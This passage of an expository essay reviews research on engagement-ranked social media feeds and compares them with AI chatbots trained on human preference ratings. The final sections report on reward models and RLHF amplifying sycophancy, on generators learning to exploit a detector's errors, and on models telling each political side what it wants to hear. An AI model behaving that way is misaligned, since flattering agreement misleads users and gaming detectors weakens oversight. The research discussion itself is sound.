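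Participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen. Those who considered it more likely placed an even lower value on the platforms, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result. To check whether people were just expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of seeing others stare at their phones, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. People wanted substantial payment for everyone to give those up, which suggests that the questions don't produce negative answers on their own. But a student can approve of maps and still think TikTok is bad for her classmates, so the large sums offered by non-users could reflect such disapproval as well as the harm of being left out. The published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), reports the same reversal, with positive welfare by the standard measure and negative welfare once the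 researchers count the effects on non-users.

These results seem to conflict with the deactivation experiments, in which people felt slightly better after quitting while others stayed. If being the only one without TikTok is so unpleasant, leaving Facebook should have lowered people's mood. Perhaps people expect to miss out more than they do. They may also value things that a question about happiness doesn't measure, such as hearing about a party or keeping in touch with a cousin. Or students on TikTok in 2023 may depend more on their platform than the adults who agreed to leave Facebook in 2020.

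### Turning the algorithm on and off

Unlike these experiments, a study by Andrew Guess and co-authors changed how a feed ranks posts. Working with Meta during the 2020 election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

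That result could mean the ranking has no political influence. It could also mean the ranking had already changed people before the experiment began, for example by introducing them to accounts they went on to follow. To test this, Gauthier and colleagues needed people who weren't yet using the ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and 24% of the people in the experiment had been using the chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people in the United States completed the study.

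The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they had. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140* | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
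| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Low well-being | +0.033 | +0.010 |

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's opinions about current issues to the right, but it didn't change which party they supported. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

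The ranked feed contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed, and 58% fewer by news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't remove all of its influence, because people still follow the accounts they added while using it. This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where people had used ranked feeds for years.

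However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The table's two columns describe different people, and those in the first had chosen a chronological feed when most users kept the default. The asymmetry persists after the researchers adjust for age, education and similar characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

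A shift in political opinion also doesn't by itself make someone better or worse off. Whether a person who changes his mind about Ukraine would approve of the change depends on which version of him we ask, as with the imaginary Bob. The last row of the table is more relevant to welfare. It summarizes answers to questions about how satisfied people were with their lives, and neither switch had a statistically significant effect on those answers.

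A null result can rule out harm only if it is precise enough. For people who lost the algorithm, the published p-value implies a 95% interval from an improvement in well-being of about 0.03 standard deviations to a decline of about 0.05. A gain as large as the 0.060 from leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely, although the two studies addressed different questions. For people who gained the algorithm, the interval, calculated the same way, runs from an improvement of about 0.04 to a decline of about 0.10. The ranked feed clearly increased their engagement, but it may have made them somewhat less satisfied with their lives, slightly more satisfied, or neither.

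### How much of the harm comes from the ranking?

Facebook's early history is a reason not to blame all the harm on ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got access to the site at different times in 2004 and 2005. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, somewhat more than people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020. Facebook had no news feed in 2004 and 2005. Students could compare themselves with others, or see that they hadn't been invited to something, without any model trained on their clicks.

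There is also evidence that personalized ranking can benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors in which personalized rankings gave shoppers substantial gains compared with showing everyone the bestsellers first. The gains were uneven, but shoppers were better off on average, at least by the value that economists infer from what people choose. Shopping is a favourable case, because customers, like Samuelson's shopper, can compare what is on offer and must pay before the shop counts a sale. Little in a list of products tempts them to keep looking after they have found what they wanted. They can still regret a purchase that an estimate based on choices would count as a gain.

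Switching a feed from ranked to chronological doesn't isolate the effect of training on engagement. On X, the switch also removes posts by strangers, brings back older accounts that the ranking had buried, and puts the newest posts first. A feed trained on what users say they value would differ from a chronological one in many of the same ways. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give people two ranked feeds that draw on the same posts and differ only in what they reward, then measure well-being as well as clicks. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on people's own feeds, is one of very few experiments that have come close to this.

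## What happened when feeds were trained on signals other than engagement?

Platforms have run many experiments with training feeds on signals other than engagement, but have published few of them. The fullest summary is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came from a workshop attended by 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. It sets out what the participants agreed on and adds public evidence where available, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

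Alternatives to engagement include quality ratings, surveys and user controls. A quality rating, such as whether a post is clickbait, is the same for every viewer. Surveys ask users about a single post, or about the platform and their lives as a whole. User controls are settings such as "see less like this".

The participants agreed that ranking by engagement brings people back. Several platforms keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. The participants also believed that many quality ratings raise retention further when a platform adds them to the ranking.

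### Short tests and long ones

Facebook once removed several quality ratings from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these ratings had demoted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

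Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. If YouTube had judged a test of that length by watch time alone, it would have kept the trashy videos, because viewers click on them right away but their disappointment builds up over many visits.

YouTube had made a bigger change in 2012, when it switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention later rose. Watch time is harder to gain by deception, because a viewer who clicks on a misleading thumbnail leaves within seconds. But it is still a form of engagement, and a video that keeps people wanting more can get a lot of it. YouTube later surveyed viewers about individual videos and used predicted answers in its ranking. One version of the survey offered five answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding",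 four of them favourable. People rarely give less than 4 on an ordinary five-point scale, so a platform needs several grades of praise to tell videos apart.

Several platforms told the workshop that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, while those from other surveys did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

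### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning conversations between people rather than passive viewing. The new objective was still a weighted sum of engagement signals. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a post earned one point for a like and thirty for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected.

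Facebook kept some users off the new ranking to measure its effect. In 2018, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Later analyses of whether people found their feed satisfying or relevant gave results that were barely significant or not significant.

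The Journal's documents also described a harm that this kind of comparison can't detect. Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier because angry posts drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its output had gone from 50% to 80% negative. Those posts also reached the users Facebook had kept on the old ranking. If a change makes everyone's feed worse, the difference between the two groups can stay close to zero.

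Facebook's response bears on the earlier question of whether platforms misread their users or simply want their attention. Staff proposed dropping a term that rewarded posts likely to be reshared many times over. The Journal reported that the company did so for political and health posts. According to an internal account of a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, he didn't want to extend the change if it would materially reduce MSI. In 2021, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook also stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. The company had understood the problem but fixed it only where it thought the harm was greatest. This suggests that it was acting on its incentives rather than misreading its users, although staff had mainly documented damage to public debate, not to users' welfare as users themselves judged it.

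### Predicting what people would say

A platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of the posts people see, so to rank by survey answers, it has to train a model that predicts how each user would answer about each candidate post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using item surveys in this way, and one reported that its predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at about 0.2.

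Suppose predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and their correlation is $r$. If a post's prediction is $z$ standard deviations above average, its expected answer is $rz$ standard deviations above average. The top 1% of posts by prediction average $z = 2.67$, so with $r = 0.2$ users would rate them about 0.53 standard deviations above the average post. Perfect predictions would give 2.67, so the platform gets a fifth of the possible gain, which may still be worth having when it selects a few posts from thousands.

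Predictions of survey answers rely partly on engagement, which brings back the original problem. If a viewer is likely to finish two videos, a model given only that information will predict the same answer for both, even if one would please her and the other annoy her. But training on surveys changes how the model uses engagement. If people often comment on posts that they then call a waste of time, the model can learn to predict a worse answer when a comment is likely. It can also use the content of the post. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

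When a company trains its feed on user surveys, it still chooses the questions. Workshop participants had often found that users answered very differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way makes a judgement the company has already made look like its users' judgement.

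User controls don't require a survey, but on most platforms at most a few percent of people use any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of users hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures the share of users who want like counts hidden.

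Rare complaints can still improve a ranking for everyone. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted dislikes. When Facebook used those predictions in its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

### Inferring value from complaints and return visits

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, studied notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. They assumed that nobody taps "See less often" on a notification they value, and used this tap, which they called the anchor, to work out how much each of a user's other actions should count.

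Let $V = 1$ if the user values a notification and $V = 0$ if not, and let $A = 1$ if she taps "See less often". Since only unvalued notifications draw complaints, for any behaviour $b$,

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0,\, b)} .$$

Suppose users complain about 0.7% of the notifications they click, and would complain about 2% of those they click and don't value. Then 35% of clicked notifications are unvalued, and a click indicates value with a probability of 65%. (The complaint rates are invented, but the result is close to the paper's.)

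The denominator is hard to estimate because nobody observes which notifications are unvalued. People usually open a notification before deciding to complain about it, so complaints are more common after a click. An analyst who ignores this and uses a general complaint rate of 1% would conclude from the same data that 70% of clicked notifications are unvalued. The researchers ran into this problem when their model left out the link from clicking and opening to complaining. Most kinds of engagement then seemed to be evidence that a notification was unvalued.

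| Behaviour | Probability of value, without the link | Probability of value, with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicking a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The researchers preferred the last column partly because it matched what they expected, and they didn't check it against surveys. The method also needed an estimate of how people behave when they don't value a notification. To get one, the researchers assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. This relies somewhat on the existing algorithm choosing notifications people value. As the researchers acknowledge, if the algorithm had been maximizing clicks, people might click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

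The high figure for replies is also suspect, because someone who replies in anger or, like Sen's nurse, out of duty may never ask to see less of the same. The anchor measures dissatisfaction only when people complain.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at when people come back. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. In their version, a post that is immediately gratifying makes another visit more likely for a short time, and a post that is useful to the user has a smaller but longer-lasting effect. In simplified form, the visit rate at time $t$ is

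$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_i \left( g_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_1} + u_i\, e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_2} \right),$$

where $\mu$ is the user's ordinary rate, $t_i$ is when she saw post $i$, $g_i$ is its gratification and $u_i$ its utility. The first effect fades over a time $\tau_1$, which is much shorter than $\tau_2$.

A gossip clip might add 0.5 visits an hour and fade over one hour, while a cooking lesson adds 0.01 visits an hour and fades over 100 hours. Ignoring any further visits these trigger, the clip produces 0.5 extra visits in total and the lesson produces 1. But after ten hours the clip has produced 0.5 and the lesson only 0.1, so a platform that checks too early will promote gossip. With enough data on when visits occur, the model can separate the two effects, at least in simulated tests.

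In real data, a long-lasting effect could also come from the kind of habit that Allcott and co-authors measured. If a month of moreish videos raised a person's visits for weeks afterwards, the model would attribute the extra visits to the videos' utility.

### Rankings built by outsiders

Independent researchers can measure outcomes that a platform might prefer not to publish. The largest such experiment is described by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer and had them install a browser extension that could change their feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension gave each of 9,386 participants either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives:

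- one moved up "bridging" posts and comments, which showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- one did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content
- one replaced some political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable
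- one added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum

These rankings mostly don't need to predict survey answers from engagement, because they use language-model classifiers to assess the text of each post. Their errors then come from the classifiers instead of the engagement model.

Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, because participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two rankings had significant effects individually, the one that added news (−0.044) and the one that also moved down toxic posts (−0.042), though the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish between the effects of the five. The overall result was significant only at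 the 5% level and was one of ten planned outcomes, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But an earlier experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and others found a similar reduction of 2.1 points.

Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The paper's subtitle describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but not quite of Facebook or Reddit. Although active time on X rose overall, the ranking based on approval from both parties reduced it.

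The researchers found no effect on well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations). The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Jonathan Stray suggests that the team had too little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". Some users may also reasonably have preferred their old feeds. Because the rankings served a public goal that the researchers had chosen, the experiment can't show how a feed built around users' stated preferences would affect them.

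Because the extension worked only on computers, participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, where most social media use takes place. The extension also started from the top 30 to 50 posts in each platform's ranking, so even the alternative feeds depended heavily on that ranking. Creators had no reason to change their posts to suit a few thousand participants. For these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects. Those effects would not necessarily be better, since MSI changed what creators posted, but not in the way Facebook had intended.

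*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, *Nature*, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that controlled the whole ranking. It used Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The original plan was to give 1,600 Americans an engagement-based, reverse-chronological or diversified feed. In the diversified feed, at least a quarter of the political content would lean towards the other party, and toxic posts and posts by very frequent posters would rank lower. Building the engagement-based feed as well allows a cleaner comparison than modifying a platform's secret ranking.

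The journal's referees liked the random assignment but doubted that the setting was realistic. Participants would open anonymous accounts not connected to their friends, and could meet the requirements by logging in twice a day and liking one post. With about 530 people per feed, the plan had enough statistical power to detect effects as small as 0.10 standard deviations, nearly four times the reduction in hostility found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. An experiment of that size is better suited to measuring what each feed contains and what its users come to regard as normal than to detecting small changes in partisan hostility.

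Users could also set the objective themselves. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a slider from −1 to 1 for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's scheme. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the ranking multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds the results. If a user sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for power gets 5 points.

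Two experiments tested whether people could tell a feed ranked by values from X's own ranking when the two appeared side by side without labels. In the first, 141 people compared feeds ranked by one of their most important values and picked the right one 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more. Guessing would give 50%. Their settings also corresponded moderately well to the values they had reported in a questionnaire.

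The order of posts in these feeds had almost no correlation with X's order (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.06, meaning about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order). The paper concludes that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, and X's algorithm had already selected all the posts. People can also recognize a feed without preferring it, and the experiments didn't test whether they were better off using it.

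Some people want such feeds. Stray's team has since built MySky, a Bluesky feed that ranks posts partly by how constructive they are and lets users adjust the ranking. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reported that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August. Because these people chose to try it, their number is weak evidence of how many would keep such a feed if it were the default.

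### Does a better signal have to cost engagement?

Training a feed on a better signal often reduces engagement at first, but the loss can be temporary. YouTube's watch time recovered after it demoted trashy videos, and Facebook seems to have benefited from its quality ratings within two years. The increase in time on X suggests that its ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there, although X may have been aiming for something else, such as replies or advertising revenue.

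These examples probably make the trade-off look easier than it is. Companies are more likely to keep and publicize the changes that worked. Clickbait is also an easy case, because it eventually harms both the user and the platform. After a platform removes it, the feed may still include videos that people regret watching but keep coming back for. For such videos, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the best sessions for the user are shorter than the ones that maximize engagement, and better measurement can't close that gap.

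Retention is a better objective than session length if people open an app more deliberately than they scroll. But if they tolerate a worsening feed until they suddenly quit, a platform that tracks only retention could discover the problem very late. Retention also counts people who return out of habit or, like the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study, for fear of missing out.

Few experiments are large enough to show whether changes that raise retention also raise well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations in a simple comparison, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01. A company can count return visits automatically,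 but it can't survey that many people for every adjustment.

Retention is therefore useful mainly as a warning when it falls. If it rises, the company still has to ask a random sample of current and former users whether their time was well spent.

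## Which features of a feed carry over to a generator trained on human picks?

The more closely a generator trained on human picks resembles a feed at each step, the more we can learn about it from the history of feeds. The table compares the two systems, with chatbots and programming assistants as the main examples of generators.

| | Feed trained on engagement | Generator trained on picks |
|---|---|---|
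| Who supplies the options | Other users, publishers and advertisers | The model itself |
| What the company logs | Clicks, replies, viewing time | Preferred answers, thumbs-ups, accepted suggestions, often whole conversations |
| Time per choice | Usually a few seconds | From one keystroke to several minutes |
| Who chooses | The people who use the feed | Paid raters, users or both |
| Who sets the objective | The platform, through its weights | The developer, by selecting and weighting training signals |
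| How often training repeats | Often, as new logs arrive | Mostly between versions, sometimes in regular rounds on live traffic |

### From the options to the next round of training

The most obvious difference is that a generator makes its own options, while a feed can only choose from content that somebody has already made. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that a party host is a strained comparison for a platform, which chooses so precisely from so much content that it resembles a host who bioengineers the chips. That image fits a generator better. The two kinds of system have also begun to merge. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a live recommender in which a language model suggests new kinds of content for a user. The researchers trained a second model on how often users played such suggestions, to align the first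 with what users wanted.

A chatbot can also collect more information than a feed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a feed observes choices among visible items, whereas people tell a chatbot about their worries and plans, and the chatbot can ask for more. A user may even explain why a suggestion was unwelcome, though the developer doesn't necessarily train on that explanation.

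In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied such picks using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factual accuracy and safety. Each person then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey hadn't mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities. People's stated priorities were still related to their ratings, since they favoured models that other participants considered strong on the qualities they valued. But a generator trained on these ratings would also learn habits of length and layout that nobody had listed as a priority.

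These people compared several answers to the same question instead of scrolling, which suggests that careful comparison alone doesn't remove the gap between what people say they value and what they reward. Longer answers may also contain more, so rewarding length isn't always a mistake. Other picks are much faster. A programmer can accept a suggested line with one key, about as quickly as people react to posts, and the evidence from Facebook suggests that fast choices can carry biases that slower ones don't.

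On a feed, the person who clicks also bears the consequences, such as a lost evening. In the usual form of RLHF, a paid rater may compare answers to a question that somebody else asked. The rater isn't tempted to keep chatting, but also never finds out what happened to the person who took the advice. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions will reward agreement more, because they share any mistake the question contains. Sycophancy here means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the conjecture is right, users' thumbs-up ratings are worse evidence than paid raters' judgments. But paid raters aren't neutral either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's state can affect the training data, and that these effects can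 grow during training.

Some developers make engagement the objective. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chat system whose developers measured the breadth and depth of users' engagement. After launching it in July 2024, they kept refining the models on large-scale user traffic, and engagement kept rising. Such a product is closer to a feed than to a model trained once on paid comparisons, because it is trained repeatedly and its objective is engagement.

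### How training magnifies a small lean

In RLHF, a reward model predicts people's preferences by giving each answer a score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of people picking answer B over answer A equal $e^{r_B - r_A}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If people pick B 55 times in 100, the difference in scores is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20.

Training increases the average score but also penalizes the generator for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $k$ is the strength of the reward relative to that penalty, the ideal result is

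$$\frac{\text{share of B after}}{\text{share of A after}} = \frac{\text{share of B before}}{\text{share of A before}} \times e^{k(r_B - r_A)} .$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically use settings that correspond to a $k$ between 10 and 100. By their calculation, even with $k = 10$, an answer that 80% of people prefer becomes 99.9999% of the output.

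A smaller bias in people's picks is enough to matter. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a generator starts by proposing styles A and B equally often, and people pick B over A 55 times in 100. Style A is worth 1 to the user and style B is worth 0.2. With $k = 10$, the odds of B are multiplied by $e^{10 \times \ln(55/45)}$, or about 7.4, so B becomes 88% of proposals. The last column of the table shows how often people would pick the trained generator's proposal over the original generator's, assuming they choose at random between two proposals in the same style.

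| Strength of training $k$ | Share of B | Average worth | Picked over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.56 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.29 | 51.9% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.20 | 52.5% |

At $k = 10$ the average worth of a proposal falls by half, and the developer sees a small improvement in picks. If the developer then starts from this generator and trains again on picks with the same lean, B rises to 98% and the average worth falls to 0.21.

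The penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour prevents a complete takeover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without it, the generator would produce only the single highest-scoring answer. The final share also depends on the starting share. If B had begun at 1%, it would have ended at 7%. The formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) implies that a style the original model never produced would stay at zero. A generator can therefore invent specific answers, but in this idealized account it can't learn a wholly new style from picks alone.

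Feeds also magnify small differences. But if nobody has posted anything in style B that morning, a feed shows users style A, whereas a generator can produce B every time.

Whether magnification does harm depends on which way people lean when the better answer is also the less pleasant one. If people had leaned 55 to 45 towards A, the same training would have raised the average worth from 0.60 to 0.91. Slocum and colleagues add that when raters disagree only because of random error, magnifying the majority's choice works like a vote and removes some of the noise.

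Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias towards agreeing with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, then generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers generated many replies and kept only the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second.

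The average pick rate doesn't always show whether training will increase or reduce agreement, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose people pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is obvious. They then pick agreement 50.5% of the time overall, but its average log odds are slightly negative (−0.04), so gentle training would reduce it. These calculations assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge could change the size of the effect.

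Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, give some idea of how much the strength of training matters. They trained two copies of a language model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave different answers to 3.1% of new political questions on which the parties disagree after gentle training, and to 40.9% after stronger training. For a larger model, Mistral-7B, the figures were 3.8% and 12.1%. Some of these differences could be chance variation between training runs, but on average they followed the party of the audience in every run.

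### Reasons to expect a wider gap than in feeds

In a feed, the options change only when creators notice what the ranking rewards and alter their work. Publishers and political parties did this after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, once they discovered that the new ranking favored anger. Training a generator on people's picks removes the wait for creators to adapt. The content manifold, the range of content a platform can reach, also grows when a company no longer needs a person to make each piece.

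Training a generator in one area can also change its answers in others. Törnberg and colleagues left all questions about one area, such as foreign policy or economic policy, out of the training, then tested the models on that area alone. The two Qwen copies still differed on 39.8% of questions on average, although the effect was weaker and less consistent for the other models. A ranking model can likewise promote a post about immigration because of past clicks on posts about welfare, but it can't rewrite the post.

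Li and colleagues emphasize adaptation to the individual. A chatbot can restate an argument to meet the user's last objection and, if it has a memory, use what it learned in later sessions. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible, and none would fail a safety check, but over weeks the chatbot keeps confirming the same account in the terms this user accepts most easily. They call this a tightening of the feedback loop and present it as a hypothesis, with no evidence yet that it does more harm than a feed.

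In the PRISM data, people's picks were not very useful for learning their individual tastes. Chen and colleagues found that information about the individual improved predictions of which answer someone would choose by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11. They had only about six conversations per person, and a chatbot with months of memory would have far more. A chatbot can also adapt without a detailed profile. After Törnberg's group trained models on examples that stated the user's party, Mistral-7B gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, though Qwen did so on only 3–4%. The test used one training run per model, so it shows that a generator can learn to tell each side what it prefers, but not how often this happens.

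### Reasons to expect a narrower one

Many people open a chatbot to get something done. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, observe that many problems with recommenders ease when users express their intent clearly, as in a search engine or an online shop, and that the most troubling side effects often come from passive designs such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Recommenders often work without any request, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. A request gives the user something to compare the result with. If she asks for a letter to her landlord, she can tell whether she got one, however charming the reply. This check is weaker when people come to a chatbot to talk, because the session has no natural end.

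Developers can train a generator directly on results that can be checked, such as whether code runs or a proof checker accepts a proof. People's liking for confident explanations then need not affect the reward. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in such a reward as a fault in the test, which can in principle be fixed. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and a program can pass every test and still be hard for the next programmer to understand. If developers train on which suggestions programmers accept, rather than on whether the code works, they lose most of this protection against people's preferences.

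Picks are also rarely the only training signal. The same model may learn from written rules, examples by experts, and another model's criticism. A developer can subtract points for unwarranted agreement. In the illustration, taking 0.20 off B's score would leave the two styles at 50% each. But B is hard to recognize because agreement is often implicit, and a generator trained to avoid a detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Platforms have corrected feeds in the same way, by building a classifier for clickbait, then another for the next problem. Stray's 2021 paper calls this process reactive because designers usually act on a problem only after it has become widespread.

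The last reason is money. Longer sessions earn a feed more advertising revenue. A chatbot subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by sending more messages, and each message uses computing power that the developer has to pay for, so the developer has a reason to finish the job quickly. But the developer still wants the subscriber to renew, and Cheng et al. (2026) report that users prefer sycophantic answers, which leaves little incentive to reduce them. Where customers pay by usage, the developer also has a motive to prolong conversations.

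### Who draws the comparison, and who doubts it

Stuart Russell used feeds as a warning about AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks gets the most clicks by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, and that more capable systems with badly specified objectives would do more harm. Carroll and colleagues' simulation showed that long-horizon training can produce such an effect, though in a simulated world they had designed to allow it. Russell's argument concerns systems that plan ahead. A generator trained to win the next comparison isn't similarly rewarded for changing its users, so his version of the precedent fits it less well than Kleinberg's.

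In 2021, Stray and colleagues treated recommenders as an existing case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves, and borrowed remedies from research on other AI systems. One was to show people a summary of their past month's use and ask them to reflect on whether they were happy with it. They also warned that replacing a bad signal can create a harder problem. A platform that switches from clicks to time in the app, for instance, may get less clickbait but possibly more addiction. The same could happen to a chatbot developer who replaces thumbs-ups with return visits.

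Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, reach similar conclusions mostly without the precedent of feeds, mentioning scrolling only as an example of something people enjoy while knowing it isn't good for them. Their main argument is that raters judge a single reply, while the effects of personal advice take weeks to appear. Someone who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals may be told each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable, but together they can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating replies one at a time won't penalize that delay. The paper calls on developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal.

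Anderson and colleagues also limit the comparison in that paper. They consider immediate preference a reasonable objective for coding, summarizing and finding information. They then answer several objections, including that measuring long-term outcomes is too noisy and too intrusive. They reply that people could opt in to a few follow-up questions, and that the alternative is to train on signals such as retention, which affect people's lives without anybody checking how. Another objection is that a developer could leave training alone and fix the problem with product features. They think those features would constantly have to counteract a model trained for approval. Experience with feeds partly supports both sides, since few people use optional controls but many keep the platform's defaults.

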